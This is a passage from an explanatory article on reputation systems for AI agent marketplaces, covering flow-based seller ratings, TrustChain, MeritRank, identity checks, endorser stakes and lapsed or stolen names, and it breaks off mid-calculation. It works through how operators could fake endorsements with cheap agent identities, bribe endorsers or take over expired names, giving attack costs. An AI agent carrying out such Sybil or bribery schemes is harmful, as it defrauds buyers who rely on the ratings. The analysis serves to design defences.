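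Processing a payment over a single link costs between $0.04 and $0.21. Single-link payments were the common case in the Ethereum data, where 87% of payments followed an earlier one between the same two parties. The cost would hardly matter for a $150 translation, but the median payment over x402, the main payment protocol for agents, is one cent, so for many purchases the check would cost several times as much as the service.

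### Rating sellers from payments already made

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid that cost by using payments agents have already made. They did the research at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Anduin only ranks sellers and doesn't block payments, so it needs no deposits, reviews or protocol changes.

It builds a network with buyers on one side and sellers on the other, and links each buyer to the sellers it has paid. A route to an unfamiliar seller has three steps. For example, if the tile company's agent has paid a document-scanning service, the route goes from the agent to that service, then to another of the service's customers, and finally to a translator which that customer has also paid. Each link's capacity is the amount paid or a related measure, such as the number of payments.

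Say the tile company has paid the scanning service $4. One other customer has paid the service $8 and Tarn $8, and a second has paid each of them $1. Anduin has three ways to rate Tarn:

- *Maximum flow* gives 4, because everything has to pass through the tile company's $4 link.
- *Summed flow* treats each customer separately, so they don't compete for that link. The first customer contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5.
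- *Amplified flow* multiplies the $4 link by the number of customers who have paid both the scanning service and Tarn. This raises it to 8 and lets the customers share it as needed, so the first can use all 8. The score is 8.

The last two ratings reward a seller for having several independent customers. Maximum flow often can't, and for 78% of buyers it left sellers tied.

Under all three ratings, an attacker that pays *m* dollars to sellers the buyer already uses can't raise its own seller's score above *m*, however many fake buyers it creates. The fake buyers can pay the attacker's seller any amount, since the money comes straight back. But the score is also limited by what the fake buyers pay honest sellers, which totals *m*. With maximum flow, the score can't exceed the buyer's own total spending either. Ramji and colleagues treat *m* as money lost, but the attacker receives the services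 it bought, so the attack costs it less if it needed them anyway.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer has already paid. This excludes the obvious strategy of first selling the buyer something genuine. Suppose Northgate's operator also owns the scanning service, where the tile company has spent $5. The operator creates 100 fake buyers, and each pays $5 to the scanning service and $5 to Northgate. All the money returns to the operator, so at 1.7 cents per payment the attack costs $3.40. Northgate's score rises to 500 under summed or amplified flow, but only to 5 under maximum flow. The proof also leaves out payments from honest buyers to the attacker's seller, which would raise its score further.

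Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They rated sellers using data from the 90 days before 21 June, then checked which new seller each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 first paid an established seller during that time. They tested whether a rating had ranked that seller first among an average of 381 candidates.

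They compared Anduin with a count of each seller's customers and with collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". In this version, it counts how many buyers who share a seller with the tile company also use the candidate. The attack cost is the least an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers:

| Rating | Correct first choice | Attack cost | Share of the 813 buyers' spending |
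|---|---|---|---|
| Customer count | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

Amplified flow reached 23.6% when it used the logarithm of the amounts paid, but Ramji and colleagues didn't calculate an attack cost for that version. Anduin therefore predicts choices about as well as collaborative filtering, but attacking it costs 23 times as much. Ranking sellers by customer count looks secure only because overtaking the most popular seller takes millions of fake payments. Getting into the top 25 of that ranking costs $310, compared with $554 under amplified flow.

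An attacker can also choose which buyers to target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and ranking first for that buyer alone would cost $291 under amplified flow, or 2.3% of what the buyer had spent. The attacker would profit if it sold that buyer a single worthless service for more than $291.

The accuracy figures measure whether Anduin predicts what buyers choose, not whether they choose well. A payment shows that a buyer tried a seller. About half of the pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and some of those buyers may have been disappointed and never returned. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller, instead of the dollars paid, raised the accuracy of amplified flow to 25.5%. It would also force an attacker to wait, though Ramji and colleagues couldn't express that delay as a dollar cost.

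### TrustChain's score and MeritRank's decay

TrustChain, whose two-signature records also need a way to discount fake partners, combines flow with other evidence. In Iftode's draft, an agent's score is

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity.

*Connectivity* is the maximum flow from the seeds to the agent, as a share of the seeds' total outgoing capacity, divided by three. *Integrity* is the share of the agent's chain that comes before the first error. *Diversity* is the number of distinct partners divided by five, capped at one. If no trust flows from the seeds to an agent, its score is zero, even with a perfect chain and many partners. Without seeds, the score is integrity alone, which Iftode warns gives no protection against fakes.

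If 30% of the seeds' capacity can reach Tarn, its chain is intact and it has four partners, then its score is 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The draft describes three independent paths as enough for full connectivity. But a share can't exceed one, so under the formula as written, no agent except a seed can score above one third.

The zero rule stops fakes that have no link to the honest network, but it does little once an attacker has such a link. Fake partners count towards diversity, so five fakes that deal with one another and with the attacker can get the maximum diversity score. Each fake can also receive the same flow through the same boundary link. Getting that link may be easy, because the draft counts signed blocks and ignores their value and outcome. Buying one cheap service from a seed is enough, as long as the seed signs the record. AgentValve, by contrast, gives a buyer no trust for making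 a payment.

Iftode allows developers to replace maximum flow with MeritRank, which is better at making fakes share. MeritRank sends random walks out from a seed and scores each member by how often they visit it. A member's endorsements divide its weight among them, as in EigenTrust, so extra fakes split what a boundary link brings in. Nasrulin and colleagues then test three kinds of decay:

- *Transitivity decay* ends a walk at each step with probability α. If α is 0.4, only about 8% of walks survive five steps, so a long chain of fakes earns little.
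- *Connectivity decay* multiplies a member's score by 1 − β if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through one other member. A group of fakes behind a single boundary link fits this description.
- *Epoch decay* reduces the weight of old feedback by a fraction γ each period, so an attacker can't live off an old link forever.

They tested these on 153 weeks of activity from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that manages a digital currency. The network had 2,057 participants, linked by likes, replies and votes. Each week, the seed endorsed the ten participants with the highest reputation. The attacker was one of those ten, which is an unusually strong starting position, and added new fake participants every week after week 20.

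The first two decays limited the attacker's gain as the number of fakes grew, and they worked best together. Connectivity decay also distorted honest members' scores less. But epoch decay increased the attacker's gain, because reducing the weight of old feedback gives relatively more weight to new feedback, which an attacker can always produce with new fakes. Systems such as AgentRank-UC, in which reports lose weight within days, may have the same weakness.

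Nasrulin and colleagues also conjecture that no reputation system can work for any kind of contribution, need no trusted party and fully resist fake identities all at once. They support this with examples, not a proof. A trusted authority that checks identities can keep out fakes for any kind of contribution. Cryptographic proofs can keep out fakes without a trusted party, but only for work that a computer can verify, such as storing a file. Ratings by other members can cover any kind of contribution without a trusted party, but they remain open to fakes. MeritRank therefore aims to limit the gain from fakes rather than eliminate it.

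### Newcomers and seeds

Requiring a link from the honest network shuts out honest newcomers along with fakes. In TrustChain, a new translator scores zero until trust can flow to it from a seed. Anduin can't rate a new seller until someone who shares a supplier with the buyer has tried it. It also can't rate anyone for a buyer that has never paid for anything, though a single payment is enough to get that buyer started. Connectivity decay penalises newcomers that have only one sponsor, as most do.

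Bazaar and AgentValve let newcomers pay to enter. In Bazaar, a new user can get links from friends, who risk their own links by helping, or leave a deposit with the marketplace. The marketplace creates links of the same value as the deposit and returns the money later if the user hasn't cheated anyone. AgentValve charges a seller a nonrefundable fee. For $150, one of its seeds extends $150 of trust to the seller, as long as the seed hasn't used up its budget for newcomers. An attacker that pays the fee and then steals $150 only breaks even, unless its victim misses the deadline and it can steal again.

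The fee also burdens honest sellers. Tarn would have to pay $150 before it could accept its first $150 contract from a stranger, and a well-funded swindler could pay more easily than a good translator just starting out. Bazaar's deposit is fairer because an honest seller gets it back, but somebody has to hold the money and settle disputes.

The choice of seeds matters just as much. AgentValve's proof assumes that all its seeds are honest. Iftode warns that an attacker who takes over a seed can use it to give trust to fake agents of their own, and suggests using several seeds, watching them for unusual dealings and replacing them from time to time. Even honest seeds favour the agents they know, and an honest group with few links to the seeds will score poorly. Anduin and Bazaar start from each buyer's own history instead, so no one seed can mislead everyone, but a buyer with a short history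 gets little help.

### Earning and buying boundary links

An attacker can earn boundary links by doing honest work. Suppose Northgate translates 200 product labels at $5 each and satisfies every customer. In Bazaar, this gives it $1,000 of links to honest users. It can then accept $1,000 for contracts that it never translates, if its links to the rest of the market are good enough. Northgate keeps what it earned from the labels as well as the $1,000 it stole.

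This still improves on a plain feedback score, which would let Northgate use the same 200 reviews to steal any amount. But it doesn't make fraud unprofitable, and it doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. A dollar of trust from a label counts as much as a dollar from a contract, so the tile company's original problem with Northgate remains. A marketplace could keep a separate network for each kind of work, but each would have fewer links and reject more honest sellers.

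Buying a link may be cheaper than earning one. In AgentValve, Northgate could ask an established agent to pay it $100 and leave positive feedback, then secretly send back $105. The established agent makes $5, and Northgate gets a $100 link. Other buyers who trust the established agent can now lose up to $100 to Northgate through that link. When they complain, their links to the established agent shrink as well. Whether $5 makes up for this depends on how much future business the agent's operator expects to lose, which is none if it plans to shut the agent down next week.

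## Making fake identities and false endorsements costly

Northgate's operator can add another fake endorser for two cents and may be able to bribe a real one for $5. A registry can raise both prices. It can charge for each identity or check who is behind it, so that 412 endorsers cost far more than $8.24. It can also make endorsers liable, so that an agent loses money or standing when a seller it vouched for cheats. Liability is a weak deterrent when identities are cheap, because an endorser that can replace itself for two cents has little to lose by lying.

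Better signatures won't make fake identities or false endorsements more costly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proves that nobody can pose as a registered agent in its identity scheme without forging a signature, but only the cost of registration limits how many valid agents one operator can register.

### The price of an identity

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging a defence by what an attacker pays for a second identity, a third and so on. Ideally, the first would be free and no amount of money would buy another. The usual requirements fall short of this in different ways:

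| Requirement | Who bears the cost | Whom buyers must trust | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Every new agent's operator | The registry, to charge everyone | Anything except that somebody paid |
| Refundable deposit | Operators, who go without the money for a while | Whoever holds the money and rules on complaints | Whether an agent without complaints does good work |
| Domain name | The operator, every year | The companies that run the naming system | How many names the owner has, or how it treats customers |
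| Verified organisation | The organisation | The checking company and official registers | Whether two companies share an owner, or keep their promises |
| Distinct human | The person, in time and privacy | Whoever runs the scan or test | Who controls the account afterwards, or whether that person is honest |

With a fee of $10 per endorser, Northgate's 412 endorsers would cost $4,120. But an honest agent selling a one-cent service would need a thousand sales to earn the fee back. A refundable deposit like Bazaar's spares honest agents that cost, but it is cheap for attackers who aren't caught. If the operator deposits $4,120 for six months and could have earned 5% a year on it, the attack costs $103.

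A domain name, such as a company's web address, is a more familiar kind of identity. The Agent Name Service, now a Linux Foundation project, builds on domain names. Sine (2026) writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that the service lets a business verify who operates an agent and whether its software or ownership has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard.

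An ordinary domain name costs roughly $10 to $20 a year, and its owner can create any number of subdomains under it for free. If a registry counted each subdomain as a separate endorser, Northgate could have all 412 endorsers for the price of one domain. Shoppers trust Amazon.com, which Sine compares agent names to, because of the company's long record. A new agent name has no record, though its owner can build one under it.

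Checking the organisation itself provides more information. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Proof, Enigma link KYB to authorized people, AI agents with biometrics* that two American companies now offer credentials that link a verified business to the people authorised to act for it, and can extend that authority to AI agents. ("KYB" stands for "know your business".) The tile company would then know whom to sue. It still wouldn't know whether five verified businesses had the same owner, since in most countries one person can legally form several companies.

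### Proof that a distinct human is behind an agent

Proof of personhood checks that each account belongs to a different human. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this check has no equivalent for agents, which have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to copy. The paper suggests that a registry might instead rely on model fingerprints, statements from operators or collateral.

World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, checks the human behind the agent. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that World's AgentKit software lets a verified person delegate that identity to agents. A website can then set limits for each human. In an example from Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, a software company's blog post, a free trial allows each person three uses, even someone with 100 agents. But Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof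 of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to get ordinary people to sign up. A market that required World's check today would therefore probably turn away most honest sellers.

A person can also pass the check and then hand the account to somebody else. This happened on a large scale at Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019 and paid each verified human an income. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Idena also tried to stop people from selling accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. Withdrawing this money ended the account's verified status, so a buyer risked paying for an account that the seller would immediately empty.

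*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that these measures worked as intended. Bots failed the puzzles, and the locked money discouraged account sales. But organisers, whom the paper calls "puppeteers", recruited people to take the test every few weeks and took control of their accounts, at best paying them in return. Twenty-three entities controlled at least 40% of accounts by May 2022 and received about 48% of the rewards. These figures are estimates because the organisers hid what they were doing. The findings reflect badly on Idena, which Nikulin founded and whose tokens he and Berman hold, and this makes them more believable.

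Idena's members earned between $2 and $14 a round for about half an hour's work. Paying 412 people to act as endorsers at those rates would cost Northgate's operator between $824 and $5,768 a round. That is at least a hundred times the price of software copies, but an operator planning a large enough theft could still afford it. Ohlhaver and colleagues also warned that newer AI models might solve the puzzles, so the puzzles may no longer work as a test.

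### Counting principals instead of agents

A buyer may not need to limit how many agents a person has, as long as it can tell which ones belong together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government and published in August 2026. Their example of a manufactured counterparty is much like Northgate's case. One agent's many identities vouch for one another until it looks like a popular business, and the false praise drowns out any warning from a real customer.

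Under the framework's remedy, each person could get at most one root credential, and every agent's identity would trace back to a verified principal. The reputation system would then disregard endorsements that all came from one principal. In the earlier four-agent network, it would merge X with its fake identity Y and ignore their endorsements of each other, so X's score would fall from 0.171 back to 0.082.

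The Decentralized Identity Foundation has taken on an existing protocol, KYA-OS, that requires an agent to prove its own identity, its user's identity and what the user has authorised it to do. *AI Identity* describes a problem in which an operator runs hundreds of copies of one agent with the same credential, and a poorly designed system counts each copy as a separate participant. Counting principals instead of agents would also solve this problem.

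Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as some evidence that identity fabrication already happens. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. Running that many agents becomes a problem if each one gets a vote, though it isn't dishonest in itself.

A registry would still have to decide how to treat agents without credentials. If it counts each one as an endorser, attackers will leave their fakes unverified. If it ignores them all, it shuts out honest people who host their own agents and have no company to issue credentials. It could count all unverified agents together as one endorser, which would stop the attack but leave each honest unverified agent with almost no weight.

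Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. They compare this gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds. Checking that two applicants are different people is much harder and costs more.

Counting endorsements by principal doesn't always work either. Suppose a software firm runs agents for 300 independent law firms. Counting by principal would keep all 300 endorsements, whereas counting by operator would reduce them to one, but a dishonest software firm could make every agent praise the same translator. And if Northgate and Brill have different principals, as in the earlier example of an invented contract, their false endorsements count in full.

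### What an endorser should stand to lose

Liability can deter real, separate parties from lying for each other. Suppose an endorser earns *g* from a false endorsement and keeps it even when someone detects the lie. The chance of detection is *q*, and a detected liar forfeits a stake *S*. The average profit from lying is *g* − *qS*, which is negative when

*S* > *g* / *q*.

With a bribe of $100 and a detection rate of 25%, the stake has to exceed $400. If the registry could also take back the bribe, the stake would have to exceed only $300.

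Agents can put more than cash at risk. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time, public audit records and payments held in escrow, though it leaves the detailed design to later work. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that weighs a one-time gain from cheating against the future income its reputation would bring. If exposure would cost Calder $250 in lost business, a stake above $150 would be enough to deter it from taking the same bribe. An agent about to shut down has no future income to lose, so it would need to stake the full $400.

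In the formula, *q* is the chance that a liar loses the stake, so somebody has to prove the lie as well as notice it. If buyers notice a quarter of false endorsements and judges uphold half of the complaints, *q* is 0.125 and the stake rises to $800. A judge can easily establish that a payment never arrived, but two translators may disagree about whether a translated contract is good enough. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 12 systems and standards for commerce between agents. Eight supported checking the evidence behind a decision only under extra conditions, and four did not support it at all.

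Wealthy attackers cause a different problem, because *g* depends on what they can do with an endorsement. If a false endorsement wins Northgate ten contracts instead of one, the operator can afford a much larger bribe. A dishonest endorser can also back many endorsements with one stake. Suppose it puts up $400, sells ten false endorsements at once for $100 each and loses the stake if anyone detects at least one. The chance of that is 94%, so it loses $378 on average but collects $1,000. Each endorsement therefore needs its own stake.

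Some systems give parties influence in proportion to their stake. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker then gains nothing by splitting a fixed stake among several identities. But an attacker with ten times as much money gets ten times the influence without any fake identities.

Stakes can also drive away honest endorsers. Suppose 5% of the sellers Calder endorses in good faith turn out badly, and judges can't tell its mistakes from lies. With a $400 stake and *q* at 25%, each endorsement costs Calder an average of 0.05 × 0.25 × $400 = $5. If *e* is the rate of honest mistakes and the stake is the smallest that deters lying, the average cost is

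*e* × *q* × (*g* / *q*) = *e* × *g*.

The detection rate doesn't change an honest endorser's expected loss, because catching more lies allows a smaller stake but also makes honest endorsers lose it more often. Calder would have to earn about $5 per endorsement to keep vouching, and most endorsers today earn nothing.

*TRUST* (2025), a proposed system for auditing the reasoning of language models, lets auditors with good records keep their stakes more often after a mistake. This helps honest auditors but also makes lying safer for anyone with a good record. If Calder's chance of losing its stake fell from 25% to 5%, deterring a $100 bribe would take a $2,000 stake, and its average cost would again be $5. It would be better to punish only provable lies, such as an endorsement for a job that never took place, and let an honest misjudgement lower the endorser's standing.

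### Borrowers who vouch for each other

Lenders have tried endorser liability on millions of people. Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made group lending famous, starting in the 1970s. In its usual form, a few neighbours borrow together, and if one doesn't repay, the rest must cover the debt or lose access to new loans. Neighbours know who is reliable and can see when a business is in trouble, so in theory they will choose partners carefully and press anyone who falls behind to repay. Many people credited this liability for the high repayment rates.

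The economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested whether joint liability explains repayment in group lending, working with a bank in the Philippines. They removed the liability from randomly chosen groups of existing borrowers, and repayment didn't get worse over the next three years. A second experiment, with new groups, found no difference either. The borrowers still met regularly and repaid in front of each other, and they presumably still wanted another loan. Those pressures may have been enough. The result weakens the common argument that group lending proves liability works, but it doesn't show that stakes are useless for AI agents, because agents that have never met would face only some of those pressures.

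### Proof of Humanity

Proof of Humanity (PoH) is a closer comparison, because its members vouch for new accounts on a blockchain and can lose their own places if a vouch proves false. Kleros, an online arbitration service, launched it in 2021 as a registry with one entry per person. Members received a regular income in a digital token called UBI. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ* describes the procedure:

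1. An applicant submits a name, a photo and a video, and pays a deposit.
2. At least one existing member, who is supposed to know the applicant in real life, vouches for them.
3. For three and a half days, anyone can challenge the application. Jurors decide disputes.
4. If nobody challenges it successfully, the applicant joins for a year and gets the deposit back.

If jurors reject a profile as a duplicate or a stolen identity, everyone who vouched for it loses their own place in the registry. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) describes an earlier design in which they would also lose a deposit. A member's vouch counts for only one applicant at a time, so members can't use the same stake to back several applicants at once.

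The first version registered almost 19,000 people, according to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity*. High transaction costs and quarrels that split the community led to a second version on a cheaper blockchain. As at Idena, some accounts belonged to real people but were controlled by someone else. In *HIP 33*, a discussion on the registry's forum, a member reported that about 120 such profiles had been removed. There hadn't been enough evidence to challenge them during registration. Removing a profile later cost money and earned no reward, and the member believed Kleros had paid for the removals.

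The same member saw that if people were rewarded for exposing puppets, someone could create a puppet, "expose" it and collect the reward. The alternative was to hold every member's deposit until their registration ended, but that would have shut out many poorer applicants, who relied on crowdfunding for the deposit and could borrow it only briefly.

Members also disagreed about what counted as cheating. In a forum thread called *PoH*, a volunteer reported that about 115 profiles were sending money to one wallet, and suspected a "farmer" who was collecting other people's income. Another member replied that the wallet's owner might be helping people to register or manage their money, and a third had changed their mind about such cases many times. *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward* accuses the judge, Kleros, of caring more about a steady flow of disputes and fees than about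 making the registry safe.

The most damaging abuse exploited the vouching rule. An application could be challenged only after a member had vouched for it, and a successful challenger won money from the applicant's deposit. Some members therefore looked for applications with mistakes and vouched for them to open them to challenge. *Removal of vouchallengers* (ludoviko.eth and herniadlf.eth, 2022) counted 57 members who had more challenged vouches than valid ones. Their vouches had led to 211 challenges and cost applicants about 25 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

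These members risked nothing, because the penalty applied only to duplicates and stolen identities, not to applications with errors. ludoviko.eth and herniadlf.eth proposed removing, for at least 120 days, anyone who had vouched for two incorrect applications. Their rule would also remove an honest member who had vouched for two friends who filled in their applications carelessly. In another forum discussion, *HIP 48*, a member suggested that each voucher give up about two weeks of income. That would make mass vouching expensive without asking jurors to judge anyone's motives, but honest vouchers would have to pay too.

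### Open entry or identity checks

Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and argues for identity checks in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Shikiar wants every action by an agent to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority. Otherwise, a shop or bank can't tell a genuine purchase from one made by a hijacked agent. Shikiar also warns against waiting, citing American card fraud, which had passed $16 billion by 2014, before the industry replaced magnetic stripes with chips.

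Bryan Ford argues in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that identity systems exclude people and that thieves or bullies can take over an identity. Ford would give every real person the right to take part without proving who they are. One method is the "pseudonym party", where people gather at the same time and each receives one anonymous token. Ford is writing about democracy, and losing a vote is worse than losing access to a marketplace, unless someone relies on that marketplace for a living.

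Proof of Humanity confirms some of Ford's concerns. Kleros acknowledges that people who can't speak, or whose religion forbids showing their face, can't register. In *About the Proof of Humanity category*, an applicant who had entered the wrong account address faced losing a deposit worth about half a month's local salary. The registry also publicly linked each member's name and face to a digital wallet, so anyone could see what the member owned and spent.

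Cryptography can protect privacy while still letting a registry count principals. A verified person holds a secret number, *s*, and every agent that person owns shows the registry the same pseudonym:

pseudonym = Hash(*s*, name of the registry).

The agent also proves that *s* belongs to someone on the list of verified people without revealing who. A thousand agents with the same owner then share one pseudonym and count as one endorser. Another registry would receive a different pseudonym for the same owner, so the two registries couldn't combine their records.

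A participant in the *HIP 33* discussion described how someone could unmask a pseudonym by getting a suspected person removed from the public list and watching which pseudonym went quiet. Pseudonyms also don't prevent the use of hired front people, and they leave a cheated buyer with nobody to sue. The tile company might accept that when it could lose $5 on a product label, but it will probably want a real name before it risks $1,800 on a supply contract.

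## Endorsers that disappear, change hands or start again

Stakes and identity checks deter an endorser only while somebody holds the identity and cares what happens to it. Suppose Tarn's two silent endorsers are Linden, which belonged to a law firm that has since closed, and Osprey, whose registered name lapsed and is now held by a stranger.

A record can stop matching the party behind it in five ways:

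| What happened | Example | Why the record misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The endorser no longer exists | Linden's firm closed | Nobody can withdraw or update the endorsement |
| Someone else took over the identity | A stranger registered Osprey's name | The new holder has trust it didn't earn |
| The software changed under the same name | Tarn's operator swaps in a cheaper model | The endorsements describe the old software |
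| The party cheats and leaves | Northgate takes payment for ten contracts and shuts down | The record looked good until the last day |
| The party returns under a new name | Northgate reopens as Eastgate | The bad record stays with the old name |

### Names that lapse or pass to someone else

ERC-8107, the proposed standard for checking trust paths between agents on Ethereum, identifies an agent by its name rather than its key, so an operator can change keys without asking its endorsers to sign again. But the holder of a .eth name has to keep renewing it. If the holder misses a renewal, anyone can register the name after a 90-day grace period.

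Suppose Osprey's registration expired on 1 March 2026, the grace period ended on 30 May, and a stranger registered osprey.eth on 2 June. Calder endorsed Osprey in January with no expiry date, so the stranger inherits that endorsement even though Calder doesn't know them. The stranger also gains control of the endorsements Osprey gave, and can endorse Northgate the same day. A path from the bar association through Calder and Osprey to Northgate then passes.

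The damage would be greater if the bar association forgot to renew its own name. Whoever registered the name next could admit any agent to every market that starts its paths there. A market can limit this damage by requiring each path to run through a named intermediary, so that the new holder can't admit an agent directly.

The expiry date that matters is the one on Calder's endorsement of Osprey. Short expiry dates on Osprey's own endorsements would not have helped, because the stranger would have issued new ones. Bryan recommends a maximum of 90 days for high-stakes work, which matches the grace period. If Calder signs while Osprey's registration is current, a 90-day endorsement expires before anyone else can take the name.

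For endorsements without such a date, Bryan recommends two checks that buyers can make themselves. In the continuity check, the buyer's software searches the registrar's public records to see whether anyone has registered a .eth name on the path again since a given endorsement. If so, the software ignores every endorsement that the name gave or received before the new registration. Renewals don't count. An honest operator that doesn't renew before the grace period ends and then registers its own name again also fails the check, so everyone who endorsed it has to sign again.

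A program on the blockchain can't search past records, so the buyer has to make this check on an ordinary computer. Someone could register the name between the check and the payment. Bryan guards against this by using the name's expiry date, which changes with every new registration. The buyer notes the expiry date during the check, and the payment program makes the payment only if that date is the same or the old grace period hasn't ended.

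The liveness check shows whether anyone controls the name now. It works for names held in a program called the NameWrapper, which ends a holder's control after a set date. A renewal record doesn't prove that someone controls the name, because some ways of renewing extend the registration but not the NameWrapper's date, which can leave a paid-up name with no controller. The check doesn't work for names outside the NameWrapper, because their old holders can go on signing endorsements after the registration expires, until somebody else registers the name.

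Neither check detects an ordinary sale. If Osprey's operator had sold the name in February, the name would have had a controller throughout and no new registration. The blockchain records such a transfer, but where it does so depends on how the operator held the name, so a buyer has to watch several kinds of record. If the operator handed over its private key instead, the blockchain would record no transfer.

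The checks also miss Linden, because its firm may have paid for the name until 2028 and the key may still exist on a disk in storage. Endorsements like Linden's end only if they have their own expiry date. The same problem could affect many endorsers at once when the Ethereum Name Service moves to its next version. Under ERC-8107, a name that migrates can no longer give or withdraw endorsements, but those it has already given stay in force.

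### Lost and stolen keys

In TrustChain, the identity is the key, so an operator that changes keys needs a way to keep its history. In the procedure Iftode calls succession, Tarn's old key signs a proposal that names the new key, and the new key signs an agreement. From then on, software treats the old key as the new one, and Tarn's past dealings count towards the new key's score. If Tarn changes keys several times, the software follows the links to the latest key.

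Requiring both signatures stops a stranger from claiming Tarn's history. But if Tarn loses the old key, it can't sign the proposal and has to start again from zero. And a thief who steals the old key can name a new key of their own, sign with both, and take the whole history.

Tarn's operator could sign a competing succession, but Iftode's draft has no rule for choosing between the two. If both successions had the same block number, they would look like a deliberate rewrite of the chain, which reduces Tarn's score to zero. One possible improvement is for each agent to name a backup key in its first block, before it has anything worth stealing.

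Succession also makes it easy to sell an identity. If the buyer received the old key, the seller might have kept a copy. Succession moves the history to a key the seller never held, and the record looks like a routine key change.

Under ERC-8107, a thief who controls Calder's name can endorse anyone and cancel Calder's refusals to rely on particular agents. Moving the name to a new key stops the thief from adding endorsements but leaves the recorded ones in place. If the thief keeps the name, the full remedy is for each of the other agents to deny it in its own records, which the thief can't change. Agents can do this only once they learn of the theft.

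An endorsement can return after its issuer has withdrawn it. Suppose Calder signs an endorsement of Osprey and gives it to a service to submit later. Calder then withdraws its support, but anyone with the signed copy can still submit it and restore the endorsement. To prevent this, Calder has to raise a counter that cancels everything it has signed that has not yet been submitted, including endorsements of other agents that it still wants to give.

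### How quickly should an endorsement fade?

With a 90-day expiry date, an endorsement counts fully on day 89 and not at all on day 91. Many reputation systems instead reduce its weight gradually:

weight = (½)^(age / half-life).

With a half-life of 90 days, an endorsement keeps half its weight after 90 days, a quarter after 180 and one eighth after 270.

The right half-life depends on how quickly the facts change. If the software behind a typical agent has an even chance of being replaced within 90 days, and the daily risk is constant, then with a 90-day half-life an endorsement's weight matches the chance that it still describes the software in use. A statement about which law firm runs an agent should fade much more slowly. TrustChain's score doesn't fade at all, so a job from five years ago counts as much as yesterday's. Iftode does allow lower scores when a buyer hasn't updated its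 copy of the records recently, but that doesn't account for the age of the dealings.

Fading is hard on reliable agents that work rarely. Suppose Tarn has received one good endorsement every 90 days for ten years. Just after the newest, the total weight is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … ≈ 2.

A newcomer with three endorsements from this week ranks higher than Tarn. If Tarn then has no suitable work for 270 days, its total falls to a quarter of an endorsement, even though it has never made a mistake. With a seven-day half-life, the longest that AgentRank-UC's designers recommend, a 90-day-old endorsement keeps about 1/7,000 of its weight.

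Northgate doesn't have this problem, because it can keep getting fresh endorsements from new copies of itself, as the attacker did in the MeritRank experiment.

Asking endorsers to sign again every few months has a drawback too. Calder would have to renew its endorsement of Tarn four times a year without having learned anything new. It would probably automate the renewals, which would then show only that its signing software was still running. It would be better to let old evidence fade towards "unknown" rather than "bad". Buyers could then see that Tarn had done forty jobs well but had no recent work, and give it a small job to find out whether it was still good.

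### A new model under an old name

An ERC-8107 endorsement has no field for the model or software version. Tarn's operator can replace the translation model, or point Tarn's name at a different blockchain account, without affecting any endorsements. Endorsements also don't show changes to an agent's instructions. Adding one sentence to those instructions could make an agent that used to recommend the best proofreader start recommending its operator's own.

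TrustChain's audit blocks, the entries that an agent signs alone, can record which model made each decision and when the configuration changed. One of Iftode's standard formats requires the model's name. A buyer could use these entries to discount endorsements from before the latest change. But an operator that wanted to hide a switch to a cheaper model would omit the entry. Hardware attestation would be better evidence, as long as it covered the model and the instructions too.

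Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, distinguish two ways a seller's record can be useful to buyers. It may help them learn about a fixed trait, such as a chef's talent, or it may give the seller a reason to behave, because cheating would drive away future customers. Replacing an agent's model undermines only the first. Fifty contracts translated well by the old model are little evidence of how well the new one translates Polish, but if the operator is the same, the operator still has a reputation to lose.

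A registry could suspend endorsements of Tarn's translation ability when its model changes and keep those about paying on time or protecting confidential files. Suspending every endorsement would discourage useful updates. Tarn could restore its record of ability by translating a set of test contracts with the new model.

The possibility of change may also improve behaviour. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) models sellers that make an effort to show they aren't hopeless. Once buyers are sure a seller isn't hopeless, it has no reason to keep making an effort, so it stops. If a seller's type can change at any time, buyers are never quite sure, and the seller keeps making an effort until its last period.

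### When it pays to cheat and leave

Suppose Northgate makes $1 of profit a week from honest work, and a dollar next week is worth 90 cents to it today. This 0.9 is its discount factor. It reflects both impatience and the risk of closing, so a perfectly patient operator with a one-in-ten chance of shutting down each week has the same factor. The value of honest trade from next week onwards is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $9.

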